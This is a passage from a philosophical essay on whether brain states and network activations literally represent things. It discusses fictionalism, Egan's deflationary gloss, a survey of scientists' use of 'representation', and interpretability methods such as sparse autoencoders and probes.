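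Such a theory could also determine whether "represents" keeps its reference. Millikan intends her account to cover both human thoughts and bee dances. If she is right, "represents" refers to the same relation in both, and Literalism is true of that word for reasons unrelated to shared equations. Shea limits his account to states that are not beliefs. If beliefs get their content in a very different way, then "the neuron represents juice" and "the monkey's keeper represents the juice as sweet" could both be literally true even though "represents" refers to a different relation in each.

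## Content as a useful fiction or an aid to explanation

Realists such as Millikan and Shea have tried to explain what makes a brain state about one thing rather than another, but they still disagree about what a frog's brain represents when the frog snaps at a fly. Some philosophers think scientists can keep saying that cells represent things even if that dispute isn't settled. Fictionalists hold that such sentences are untrue but useful to treat as true. Frances Egan holds that these brain states are real causes, and that people choose how to describe their content to suit what they are trying to explain.

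### Representation as make-believe

A fictionalist about something thinks people can talk about it usefully without committing themselves to its existence. Drayson (2021), in *What we talk about when we talk about mental states*, notes that philosophers have suggested this about numbers, possible worlds and moral facts. If they are right about numbers, someone who says there is a prime between 8 and 12 is speaking within a story, much like someone who says Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street.

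*Fictionalism about Neural Representations* (Sprevak 2013) applies the idea to the representations that cognitive scientists ascribe to the brain. Fictionalism seems to avoid a hard problem, since nobody has to explain how a cell's firing can be about a fly if it isn't about anything. Scientists could also keep a way of talking that would be hard to give up. But Sprevak thinks the view faces two serious objections. One is that it doesn't avoid the problem of explaining representation. The other is that fictional representations can't provide the explanations that cognitive science needs from them.

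Pretending can be a good way to keep track of real things. The philosopher Kendall Walton compared works of fiction to props in children's games. For example, children in a wood may agree that every tree stump is a bear. A stump behind a bush is then a bear in the game even before anyone finds it. A child who counts three bears when there are four stumps has miscounted.

Some fictionalists have used Walton's idea to interpret *predictive processing*, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and corrects itself when the input differs. In one model, cells in the deep layers of the cortex send signals down towards the sensory areas in a slow rhythm, and cells nearer the surface send signals back up in a faster one. Theorists call the first kind of signal a prediction and the second an error. On the fictionalist reading, these labels belong to a game in which the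 signals are the props. The labels help theorists describe how large groups of cells affect one another without following each cell, but detailed descriptions of the machinery tend not to use them. For example, according to the theory, the brain gives more weight to errors that it estimates to be precise, but theorists can explain how cells do this by mentioning only receptors that strengthen or weaken the response at a synapse.

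One might doubt that fictionalism avoids the problem of explaining representation. The children's game has a rule that anyone can state, which is that stumps count as bears. The fictionalist needs a rule for when a cell counts, in the story, as representing a fly and not a speck. If the rule is based on what the cell's firing correlates with and how the frog uses it, the fictionalist has given a theory of content and added only that it holds in the story. If there is no such rule, it is hard to see how scientists could test one ascription of content against another.

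Pretending also seems to be a mental state with a content of its own, so a fictionalist about all mental states may have to mention one in order to state the view. Critics call this problem cognitive collapse. Toon, in *Fictionalism and intentionality*, defends the claim that the mind as an inner world of representations is only a useful fiction, and argues that the view can avoid the collapse. Someone who is a fictionalist only about parts of the brain has an easier answer. The scientist does the pretending, and she might really have thoughts even if none of her cells represents anything. (Lycan couldn't give this answer, because he thinks that a person's thoughts are contentful states of her parts.)

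The objection about explanation is that something fictional can't cause anything. If a frog leaps at a pellet, a biologist may say that it leapt because its brain misrepresented the pellet as food. This can't be why it leapt if nothing in its brain represents anything. Scientists also usually infer from a successful explanation that the things it mentions exist. Fictionalists have to say why they reject that inference for representations but accept it for other things that cognitive scientists posit.

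Fictionalists who defend this reading of predictive processing reply that they have a specific reason for it, which is that nobody has shown how content could arise from physical facts. They also think that the brain only has to resemble a predicting machine in certain important respects for the theory to succeed, and that this resemblance explains the success as well as the claim that the brain really is one. The reply is fair, but fictionalists still have to specify those respects. If they are the correlations and uses that Shea describes, he can answer that a brain with all of those features does represent things, in his technical sense. The fictionalist would then need a new reason to deny it, because the complaint that nobody can explain content would no longer apply.

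### What Marr's edge detector computes

Egan agrees that an explanation of how the brain works can do without content, but she doesn't think scientists who mention it are pretending. *How to think about mental content* (Egan 2014) sets out her view using a filter from David Marr's theory of early vision. The filter finds places in the retinal image where the brightness changes sharply.

It first blurs the image, replacing the brightness at each point with an average of that point and its neighbours, in which nearer neighbours count for more. This removes small random variations. It then works out how quickly the slope of the brightness is changing. A simplified version for a single row of points would replace each value with a quarter of its left neighbour, half of itself and a quarter of its right neighbour. To get the output for a point, it would add the blurred values on either side and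 subtract twice the blurred value at the point itself. In this invented example, the brightness jumps from 10 to 50 halfway along the row:

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After blurring | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The output changes from positive to negative between points 4 and 5, where the brightness jumps. Marr called such a change of sign a *zero-crossing*. Where the brightness rises steadily, as in 10, 20, 30, 40, the output is zero, so gradual shading across a wall produces no zero-crossing.

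The full filter computes a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian. Egan emphasises that Marr treated this mathematical description as the one that matters for the theory. That description includes nothing about edges or light. The filter would compute the same function in an auditory system, or in a world where light behaved very differently.

She makes the same point about reaching for things. Suppose a person's hand is 10 centimetres to the right of a fixed point and 5 centimetres in front of it, and a cup is 30 centimetres to the right and 20 in front. On one theory of motor control, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the cup's, which gives a movement of 20 centimetres to the right and 15 forward. A sailor who knows where his ship and a buried treasure are relative to his home port can set a course by the same subtraction.

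The mathematics alone doesn't explain how anyone sees, so Egan adds general facts about the surroundings in which the filter normally works. In our world, if sharp changes in brightness appear at the same place under several degrees of blurring, there is probably something there, such as the boundary of an object or a change in the surface or the lighting. Egan calls these facts the *ecological component* of the theory. What she calls the *theory proper* consists of these facts, the function, the steps that compute it and the physical structures that carry out those steps. She argues that this is enough to explain how the filter helps people see what is in front of them.

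### What the gloss adds

Vision scientists usually go further and say that a structure the visual system builds from zero-crossings represents an edge. Egan calls this a *gloss*, an informal description that connects the theory with what it was supposed to explain. For example, we may want to know how someone sees where a table ends, but the theory describes arithmetic on brightness values. The gloss shows how that arithmetic amounts to seeing the table's edge. It also helps readers remember what each stage of processing contributes. Early in an investigation, it can stand in for a mechanism nobody has worked out yet.

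Mistakes also depend on the gloss. In dim light, the woman may take a shadow for a step, even though her visual system has done its usual arithmetic correctly. Egan says it has misrepresented the shadow as an edge, but only relative to the task of seeing what is where. If the filter were damaged and gave the wrong output for point 4, it would have got the arithmetic wrong as well.

Scientists can't choose any gloss they like. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2018), Egan points out that nobody could justifiably interpret a system's states as representing share prices unless those states tracked the stock market. The system must also use the states in a way that helps with the task. Egan thinks that more than one gloss can still meet these requirements, and that scientists choose between them according to what they want to explain. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental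 Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she applies this to the frog in reply to a reader's comment. A scientist might say that the frog's state means "fly" to explain the frog's place in the pond, "food" to explain how it survives, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how its prey-catching mechanism works.

In her 2014 article, Egan imagines a visual mechanism called Visua, whose states vary with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, a physical duplicate of Visua responds to shadows, and tracking shadows helps the creatures there see their surroundings. The two mechanisms compute the same functions in the same way. A publisher wants to sell one textbook on both planets, so the textbook's author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes both edges and shadows. Sales fall on Earth, where readers dislike the new word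 and need an appendix to learn how edgedows help anyone see a table. The publisher then pairs the same theory with a different gloss on each planet.

The story shows that an accurate description can be useless to its readers, but it less clearly shows that content is a matter of convenience. Shea could say that the mechanism represents edges here and shadows there, because a different correlation helped it with its task in each place, and that the textbook's description is simply vague enough to cover both. To answer this, Egan needs her further claim that the facts don't determine a single content even on one planet.

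### How a gloss differs from a fiction or a metaphor

Egan denies that she is a fictionalist because fictional things don't cause anything, whereas the filter's output affects later stages of vision, whatever anyone calls it. She compares such states with genes, which biologists group by the proteins they help to produce, ignoring many of their chemical details. A fictionalist could accept all this and say that only the content is fictional. They would still disagree about the sentence "this state represents an edge", which the fictionalist thinks is false outside the pretence. Egan thinks that the state has content and can be accurate or inaccurate, but only relative to a gloss. Similarly, "the hotel is on the left" may be true for a driver heading north and false for one heading south, though neither is pretending.

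A gloss pairs a state with a condition, such as there being an edge at a certain place, and the state counts as accurate if the condition holds. This doesn't liken the state to anything else, so a gloss isn't a metaphor either.

McDowell contrasts the frog's eye, to which he gives only as-if content, with the frog itself, which he thinks is literally informed about flies. Egan makes no such contrast. In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of Egan's book, Orlandi (2026) explains that Egan extends her account to people's beliefs. On this account, when we say that someone believes it is raining, we use a sentence to pick out a complex of causes in her that helps explain what she does, much as we use a number to pick out a temperature. If Egan is right, the content of the whole animal's states depends on a gloss just as much as the content of its optic nerve does.

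The linguist Noam Chomsky rejects content more thoroughly. He holds that the question of what a frog's visual states represent is meaningless, because the theory of frog vision contains no notion of content. On his view, "represents an edge" is only a convenient label for a structure that plays a certain role in processing. Egan agrees that this kind of content is not part of the theory proper, but she thinks Chomsky misses the purpose of the gloss. Seeing is something people can do well or badly, and the gloss is needed to show that a theory about brightness values is a theory of seeing.

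Egan also thinks that Chomsky overlooks a second kind of content, which does belong to the theory. When we say that the filter computes a function, we treat its inputs and outputs as representing numbers. Egan calls this mathematical content. But she denies that the filter has any special relation to the numbers, and compares it to an object that weighs seven grams, which has no special relation to the number seven. Orlandi reasonably asks whether something so slight deserves to be called content. Egan could drop the word without losing much, because her explanation of how the filter works would stay the same.

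### Finding the vehicles without the contents

The Brains Blog, a website on the philosophy of mind, held a symposium on Egan's book. In their contribution, *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies argue that she can't be a realist about vehicles while treating their contents as optional, because neuroscientists use the contents to find the vehicles. Experimenters record a jumble of electrical activity and look for a signal that correlates with a feature of the experiment, such as the moment a cue appears. They provisionally take the signal to represent the cue, then revise their ideas about the signal, its content and its function together. They may start by counting a cell's impulses and later decide that the timing of the impulses matters, or that the vehicle is a pattern across many cells.

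Mace and Roskies suspect that Egan puts content outside the theory only to avoid explaining it. They expect her view to turn out to be either realism about contents or the view that vehicles, too, depend on our purposes.

Egan answered a similar objection in the comments on her summary. She agreed that scientists begin with an ability, such as locating prey, that they describe in terms of content. But she argued that they can test which features of the surroundings an internal state tracks without deciding what the state means, and that starting with a description in terms of content doesn't mean their final explanation will mention content.

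This answer seems right about how people discover vehicles. Geneticists found the gene for cystic fibrosis by studying families with the disease, but one can explain how the gene's protein lets chloride through a cell membrane without mentioning the disease. Mace and Roskies themselves allow that a finished theory might describe in purely causal terms what a piece of neural tissue does, though they think it would be a mistake to judge the science by that result alone.

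A harder worry to answer is that the brain's activity can be divided into vehicles in more than one way. Suppose an experimenter shifts each of a cell's impulses by a few milliseconds without changing their number, and one group of cells responds exactly as before. She has learned, without assigning any content, that the timing makes no difference to that group. But the timing may affect another group that contributes to a different ability. If so, whether the vehicle is the number of impulses or their timing depends on which ability she wants to explain.

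In *Evaluating Neural Representations*, Chirimuuta (2024) stresses that the brain's complexity pressures scientists to use methods and models that drastically simplify it. Mace and Roskies cite her as taking a pragmatic view of both vehicles and contents. Egan can accept part of this view. Her choice of what to explain may determine which causes she mentions, but it doesn't create them, just as a road map and a railway map can show different features of the same country and both be accurate.

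*Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* raises a further question about what makes two vehicles the same. Egan compares a person thinking about water with her physical duplicate on a planet where a different liquid fills the rivers. Egan says the two contents, water and the other liquid, can pick out the same underlying state, or vehicle, just as 212°F and 100°C pick out the same temperature. The review objects that both figures refer to the boiling point of water, whereas the two contents refer to different substances.

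Egan's comparison is about the state in each person's head. If two towns used identical locks, the same kind of key could open the post office in one and the bakery in the other. The names "post office key" and "bakery key" mention different buildings, but the keys are alike. Egan must assume, however, that mental states are of the same kind when their underlying causes are. Tyler Burge would reject this, because he thinks a person's surroundings help determine which mental states she has.

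### Whether several possible contents amount to none

Orlandi is unpersuaded by Egan's main reason for treating content as a gloss, which is that no physical relation seems to single out one content for a state. Orlandi argues that our inability to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that the answer depends wholly on our interests. A state can also have a meaning in one system even if it could have meant something else in another. A certain type of barometer, for example, can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge depending on where someone installs it, but it measures something in each place. Orlandi also thinks that Egan begs the question by assuming that the same filter would have states of the same kind in a visual system and an auditory one, since a realist might sort the states by what they represent.

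The frog example is a reason to side at least partly with Orlandi. The rival contents differ on whether a frog is mistaken when it snaps at a pellet, but under all of them it is mistaken when it snaps at an experimenter's hand. If a response is a mistake under every reasonable gloss, then whether it is a mistake doesn't depend on which gloss a scientist picks. Egan could reply that it still depends on our wanting to explain how frogs catch prey. That dependence is much weaker, because frogs have to catch prey whether or not anyone wants an explanation.

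Orlandi also asks why the computational description of a system predicts its behaviour so well. A realist can answer that the system really computes with states that have content. Egan can answer that the filter's zero-crossings tend to occur at the boundaries of objects, and that later stages of vision use this correlation. Shea would say that the same correlation and use give the state its content. He and Egan therefore agree about nearly everything that happens in the visual system. They disagree about whether these facts narrow the possible contents enough to count as fixing one, and about whether an explanation loses anything by leaving content out. Shea thinks it loses the pattern that many different successful movements share.

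In *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, Mazviita Chirimuuta uses Sellars's distinction between the space of reasons and the space of causes to object to the conclusions that Egan draws from the science. If scientific explanations may mention only causes, they will leave out content whether or not there is any, so its absence from them isn't a discovery. Chirimuuta quotes a passage in which Egan sympathises with philosophers who want to eliminate content, and says that notions like representation "will eventually drop out of the account" if science is to explain our cognitive abilities. Chirimuuta replies that this gives us no reason to think less of those notions in our dealings with people who have reasons for what they think, which is where they belong. This is a good defence of the content of people's beliefs, but it does little to show that the edge detector's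 states have content, since the edge detector has no reasons for its output.

According to the review that compared temperature scales, Egan's book distinguishes naturalism as a scientific method from the doctrine that everything reduces to non-mental facts, and she accepts only the method. Hochstein, in *When Naturalisms Collide*, argues that philosophers can't separate the two projects or rely on either to support or constrain the other. If so, Egan can't set aside the question of what content is as easily as she hopes.

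### Representations as theoretical posits

Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, considers what would justify believing in neural representations. A *theoretical posit* is something scientists suppose exists because a theory mentions it. Scientific realists hold that we should believe in posits if our best-supported theories need them to explain what we observe, even if nobody can observe the posits themselves. Drayson thinks that neural representations are theoretical posits, and that people who argue about them usually take scientific realism for granted.

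Drayson defends this against Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini, who claim that neuroscientists have already observed representations in the laboratory. Many of their examples are maps in the brain, for which the evidence comes mostly from functional magnetic resonance imaging. This technique measures oxygen in the blood, from which researchers infer the activity of neurons. An electrode in a single cell measures that activity more directly. But Thomson and Piccinini's definition requires a representation to have a content and a suitable role in guiding behaviour, and an electrode cannot detect either. Researchers record the activity and then use a theory to conclude that it represents something. Drayson compares this to inferring from puddles that it has rained, rather than seeing the rain.

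Another argument appeals to manipulation. The philosopher Ian Hacking believed in electrons because physicists could spray them onto a metal ball to change its charge, and he thought this belief didn't depend on any particular theory of them. Bence Nanay makes a similar claim about the representations that guide our movements, and cites experiments in which people reach for objects whose size or position the experimenter has changed. Drayson replies that these experimenters manipulated the objects, and only inferred that a representation had changed as a result.

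Thomson and Piccinini have a better example, in which the experimenters did change something in the brain. In 1990, researchers electrically stimulated cells in monkeys' brains that respond to motion in a particular direction, and the monkeys moved their eyes in that direction more often. But Drayson points out that someone who doesn't believe in neural representations can accept this result. The experiment shows that the cells' activity affects the monkeys' eye movements, and concluding that the activity also represents motion requires a theory of content.

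Given Drayson's argument, it matters whether Egan is right about what belongs to the theory. Suppose the best theory of edge detection consists of a mathematical function, the cells that compute it and some facts about the boundaries of objects. A scientific realist should then believe in the vehicles, but has no reason to think content is more than a gloss. If Mace and Roskies are right that the content belongs to the theory, the realist should believe in the content too.

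Bas van Fraassen, who rejects scientific realism, thinks that we can accept and use a theory while remaining neutral about everything in it that we can't observe with our unaided senses. Someone who agrees with him can treat "this cell represents a fly" like any statement about electrons. But a fictionalist who believes in electrons needs a reason to treat neural representations differently.

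## How scientists use the word representation

Several of the arguments so far depend on what scientists mean by their words. Bennett and Hacker say that neuroscientists use psychological words in their ordinary senses, Figdor says that the words keep their ordinary reference, and Egan says that talk of content is an informal gloss on a theory that could do without it. All of them rely largely on examples they chose themselves. Luis Favela, who is both a philosopher and a cognitive scientist, and the philosopher Edouard Machery instead surveyed a large number of researchers.

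### A survey about faces and houses

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, described imaginary experiments to respondents and asked whether the word "representation" applied, rather than asking them to define it. They sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and advertised on blogs and mailing lists. The survey was completed by 736 people. They excluded several groups from the analysis, including people below graduate level and the few who called themselves cognitive scientists. Judging by their statistics, about 520 people remained, split fairly evenly between neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers.

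In a typical scenario, a volunteer looks at pictures of faces and houses while experimenters record activity in the fusiform face area, a brain region known for responding to faces. Respondents saw a graph of the activity and rated six descriptions of it, from 1 for "strongly agree" to 7 for "strongly disagree". Three of the descriptions imply that the activity is about something: it represents faces, is about faces, or identifies them. Two mention only causes and effects (the area responds to faces or processes them). The sixth is that the activity carries information about faces.

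Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to agree that the area responds to faces, processes them and carries information about them. For "represents", "is about" and "identifies", their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree", and the answers clustered around that midpoint rather than splitting into two opposed camps. In the first set of questions, the choice of description accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in the answers, and the respondent's discipline for 0.3 per cent. Yet an overwhelming majority in all three disciplines said that cognition involves representations.

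Favela and Machery also varied the scenarios, to see what makes scientists more willing to say "represents":

| What differed between scenarios | Effect on "represents" |
|---|---|
| Activity of a single neuron, or of a whole brain area | None found |
| A response to faces alone, or to houses as well | Clear among psychologists, uncertain among neuroscientists |
| A mere correlation with faces, or activity that contributes to a wider network | None found |

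(The result for neuroscientists in the middle row was close. If the difference between the scenarios had no effect on them, chance would still produce a gap that large about 6 per cent of the time.)

In the last scenario, a brain area that responds to faces responds once to a house. Favela and Machery predicted that scientists would be willing to call this response a misrepresentation. On average, the neuroscientists and psychologists disagreed that it was one. The philosophers were less reluctant.

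### What the answers in the middle mean

Favela and Machery conclude that scientists' concept of representation is imprecise. They think researchers should have some idea of what makes a pattern of activity a representation, or of what follows if it is one, even though a science needn't define all its terms. They illustrate the harm with brain areas that control movement, which sometimes become active when people merely think about a concept. Some researchers take this activity to be part of how the brain represents the concept, and others call it a side effect. More scans won't settle this disagreement without a clearer idea of what a representation is.

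In their 2023 article, Favela and Machery suggest either making the concept more precise or no longer using it, and don't choose between the two. In *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation in the Neural and Psychological Sciences”*, a summary for the Brains Blog, they doubt that either would work, since scientists take little notice of philosophers' definitions and the word is so widely used. They add a third option, which is to accept the imprecision. Biologists in different fields have long used "gene" in somewhat different ways, and a stricter definition might have made it harder for them to talk to each other.

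They also conclude that the concept is "confused", meaning that scientists use one word both for representations and for natural signs, such as smoke, which can't misrepresent anything. That would explain why scientists won't say that the brain misrepresents a house.

The survey's other results count against this diagnosis. If respondents took representations to be natural signs, they should have accepted "represents" as readily as "carries information", and they didn't. The reluctance also has simpler explanations. Someone who isn't sure that the area represents faces has no reason to say that it misrepresented a house. A reader of the précis suggested that scientists may just want to know more about what an area does before they say that it made a mistake, and Machery conceded that the data couldn't rule this out.

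A neutral answer may also mean "it depends what you mean". Andrew Richmond points out in his 2023 commentary on the survey that philosophers tend to be particular about how they define "representation", and respondents who knew this might reasonably have answered neutrally.

In 2025 the neuroscientist Paul Middlebrooks brought Favela and Machery together with three of their critics for a podcast, *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* Egan, one of the critics, applied her view of the gloss to the survey and said that neuroscientists have only causes and correlations in mind. Machery replied that, if so, the respondents should have treated "represents" like "responds to".

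In the stretch reflex, a muscle contracts when something stretches it. Sensors in the muscle respond to its position and speed, but the neuroscientist John Krakauer said that physiologists seldom describe them as representing anything. He said that when researchers find the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex, during a task that involves thinking, they call it a representation. Machery thought this plausible and said that researchers could test it by analysing published texts. If Krakauer is right, scientists' use of the word depends partly on how intelligent the task seems, rather than on what anyone has discovered about the cells.

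Krakauer wants neuroscientists to stop using the word "representation" for mere correlations, because doing so makes them think they have begun to explain the rich mental representations that people lose in Alzheimer's disease. Rosa Cao, a philosopher who trained as a neuroscientist, would accept both uses as long as neuroscientists don't confuse them.

### Concepts that do more than sort

Richmond's main objection is that Favela and Machery assume a concept is useful to science only if it sorts things into those that fall under it and those that don't. People who study disinformation sometimes treat it as a virus so that they can use epidemiologists' mathematical models. As Richmond says, they aren't claiming that it belongs in the same category as measles. A survey that asked them whether a false rumour is a virus would miss the point of the comparison.

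Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, suggests that "represents" helps scientists in a similar way. One of his examples is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the movements of heavenly bodies. It contains a pin that slides in a slot, and researchers describe what this part does in terms of the moon's uneven motion across the sky. By thinking of the part as representing the moon, they can use what they know of astronomy as a model of the machinery. Neuroscientists can likewise use the layout of a maze as a model of how a rat's place cells affect one another. Richmond says this works whether or not the part "really" represents anything.

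This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abolish the word because of the survey, but the virus example fits the results badly. Disinformation researchers know what a virus is, and would presumably deny at once that a rumour is literally one. The neuroscientists in the survey neither accepted nor rejected "represents", which suggests that they are less sure what the word requires. *Experimental philosophy of science* (2026), which repeats the objection and the example, allows that "virus" may be a metaphor here. If "represents" is also a metaphor, Richmond's defence of its usefulness doesn't support the view that scientists mean it literally.

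Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, accept that the concept is ambiguous but think this is unavoidable for now. Scientists want neural representations to explain abilities such as memory, and nobody knows whether the explanation will involve single cells, networks or something else. Defining the concept now would rule out possibilities that the evidence leaves open. The paper also gives an example in which usage is less loose than the survey suggests. If you press on your closed eye, you see a patch of light, because cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists still say that these cells represent light, since vision depends on their response to light. So scientists at least sometimes use "represents" to mean more than "responds to".

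### Information, usefulness, format and use

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare how philosophers, neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists use the word "representation". They distinguish four things that may be true of an internal state: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, the information is in a format that other parts of the system could use, and the system actually uses it. They don't propose a definition of representation, and say that even they might not agree on one.

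Their example of usefulness is a rat looking for food in a maze. Information about the texture of the walls is useless to it unless it decides to climb out. Usable format is a less familiar idea, so an invented example may help. Suppose the food is on the right whenever exactly one of two cells is firing, and on the left when both or neither are. Anyone who can see both cells can tell where the food is. But suppose a later cell simply multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results, and fires if the total passes a threshold. No choice of weights and threshold will make it fire for "right" and stay silent for "left".

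If a third cell fires only when both of the others do, the later cell can give each of the first two a weight of 1 and the third a weight of −2. The total is 1 when exactly one of the original cells fires and 0 otherwise, so a threshold of one half separates the two cases. The third cell adds no information, because its activity depends entirely on the other two, but it puts the information into a format the later cell can use. Researchers call information that a weighted sum can extract *linearly decodable*. The output of the retina contains information about which object someone is looking at, but not in this form, and much of the later processing in the visual system seems to convert it.

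The fields differ in how many of these qualities they require. Computer scientists often require only information. They call the activity in any layer of a neural network a representation of the input, and in this sense a person's heart rate represents how excited she is. Many studies of brains and artificial networks look for useful information in a usable format, usually by testing whether a linear decoder can extract it. Philosophers, and some neuroscientists, want evidence that the system uses the state, such as the 1990 experiment in which stimulating cells that respond to motion changed monkeys' eye movements. Some philosophers also require the state to have a history of selection for that use.

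Researchers don't always keep to one standard. At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which standard they had in mind when they thought about representations, and which they applied in their publications. Some thought that a representation had to be used, but published evidence only that the information was usable. Nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that some scientists may have given neutral answers in the survey because they expect more of a representation than a recording can show.

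These standards also differ on what counts as a mistake. Someone who puts on glasses with prisms that reverse left and right will reach to the wrong side of a cup. Her visual system still carries as much information about the cup as before, so a standard that requires only information can't count this as misrepresentation. It can count as misrepresentation under a standard that includes use, because the state in her visual system makes her reach as though the cup were somewhere else. The survey's scenario about the house described an odd brain response but apparently no one who mistook a house for a face, so a scientist who looks for errors in what a state leads to would have found no mistake.

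### A cell whose activity nothing uses

Suppose a cell in a monkey's brain fires whenever most of the dots on a screen move left. A linear decoder can read the direction from the cell's firing almost perfectly. But silencing the cell changes neither the monkey's choices nor the activity of any other cell the experimenters can record.

The cell represents leftward motion by the broad standard common in computer science. It also meets the standard of a decoding study, because the direction matters to the monkey's task and other cells could use the format. It doesn't represent anything by a standard that requires actual use. Shea would agree, because the correlation doesn't help the monkey with its task.

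They all agree about what the cell does. Baker and colleagues infer that whether it *really* represents motion matters much less, because there are several legitimate ways of being a representation. They add that one can still ask whether the brain has the structure that a given theory ascribes to it, which is the important question here. If someone decodes the direction from this cell, calls it a representation, and then says that the monkey chose "left" because of it, her claim about what caused the choice is false, and a broader definition of representation won't make it true.

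Showing that nothing uses a cell is also harder than the example implies. Other cells may do the same job, so silencing one makes no difference. The cell may also matter only for learning. Baker and colleagues describe someone who memorises a phrase in a foreign language by its sound alone. The memory does little for her until she learns the language, and then it begins to guide her replies. If an engineer connected the cell to a robotic arm that moved left whenever the cell fired, the arm would use the cell's activity, but the cell would still do nothing for the monkey's choices.

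On a historical theory such as Neander's, whether the cell represents motion also depends on its past. If it evolved to guide choices and an injury has cut its connections, it may still represent motion, like the retinal cell in the dish. If cells of its type never had such connections, it doesn't, even though the experimenters would get the same recordings in both cases.

### What usage can settle

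How scientists use a word is evidence of whether they mean it literally, but their use of "represents" doesn't fit any of the usual accounts well. The respondents accepted it less readily than "carries information", which suggests that it isn't a technical term for a correlation. They might also have been readier to find a mistake in the response to the house if they had firmly in mind the ordinary sense of the word, in which a map can be wrong. The results for "represents" therefore give little support to Bennett and Hacker's claim that neuroscientists use words in their ordinary senses. The survey didn't test their claim about "believes", or Figdor's about "decides", because it didn't include those words.

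We learn much less from usage about whether parts of the brain have content. Suppose "represents" always meant "correlates with" in neuroscience journals. The frog's fibre would then represent flies, but only in the sense that smoke represents fire, and Shea and Millikan could still ask their question in other words. If every neuroscientist meant instead that the fibre's firing could be true or false, they might all be mistaken, like people who call whales fish.

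Scientists' use of the word can still help a philosopher such as Shea decide which property to investigate, but it doesn't show which states have that property. Polling frog researchers on whether they prefer to say "food" or "small dark moving thing" wouldn't show whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it.

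## Testing whether a part of a trained network represents something

Neuroscientists can record from only a tiny fraction of a brain's cells, and they can rarely change one cell's activity without disturbing others. Someone who studies a language model can read every number inside it, change any of them, and run the model again on the same sentence. This should make it easier to find out what, if anything, a part of a language model represents. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks.

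A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Between input and output, the text passes through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a numerical value, its *activation*, so a layer's activity at any moment is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. One can picture this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit.

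### What researchers call a feature

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, provisionally describe a *feature* as a correspondence between something inside a model and an external condition, where the model relies on that correspondence to carry out a task. Early work on image-classifying networks suggested that single units might encode features such as red or a vertical edge. In larger networks, units often don't match features one to one. Many researchers now suspect that a feature is usually a direction across many units, and that networks fit in more features than they have units by letting the directions overlap slightly. They call this *superposition*.

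A tiny invented example shows how it could work. Suppose a layer has only two units, but the model needs to keep track of whether a text is in French, whether it is a recipe and whether it is a legal document. It could give each of these a direction:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Recipe | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Legal document | −0.5 | −0.87 |

An English recipe puts the units at −0.5 and 0.87. We score how strongly this activity points in each property's direction by multiplying each unit's activity by its number in that property's row, adding the results, and counting a negative total as zero. The English recipe scores 1 for "recipe" and 0 for the other two properties. A French recipe adds the first two rows together, which puts the units at 0.5 and 0.87, and scores about half for "French", half for "recipe" and 0 for "legal document". Unit 1 alone couldn't distinguish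 a recipe from a legal document. The scheme fails if all three properties occur at once, because their directions cancel out. A layer with thousands of units can have a great many directions that are nearly at right angles, so they interfere with each other much less.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. It turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Each number *f* in the list has its own direction *d*, of length 1, and the rebuilt activity is *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … Training makes the following total as small as possible:

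(error in the rebuilt activity)² + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The second term is a penalty for using many directions at once, and λ sets its weight. Once the autoencoder has learned its directions, researchers look at the passages that make a particular number large and give that number a label, such as "French". *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) classes this kind of method as unsupervised, because researchers find the features first and then work out which concepts they match.

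As Williams and colleagues point out, "feature" sometimes means a part of the model, such as a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction is a vehicle, and the property is its content if it has one. Researchers who report that a network has 16,000 features are counting vehicles. If they report that it has learned the feature *French*, they are ascribing a content. An autoencoder finds candidate vehicles. The claim that one of them is about French is a further hypothesis, and at first the only evidence for the label is which passages activate that candidate strongly.

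### Three conditions and how to test them

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, works out how to test hypotheses about what part of a trained network represents. In one of her examples, an early language model called BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. To check this, we need to know what it would mean for a network to represent a word as a verb, and to do so mistakenly.

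Harding takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept, and treats them as building blocks that different theories of representation can use:

- *Information*: the layer's activity, across many inputs, carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activity could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property in a particular input.

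Researchers can test whether a network's activations carry information about a property by training a *probe*, a simple classifier, on activations from labelled examples. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations carry that information.

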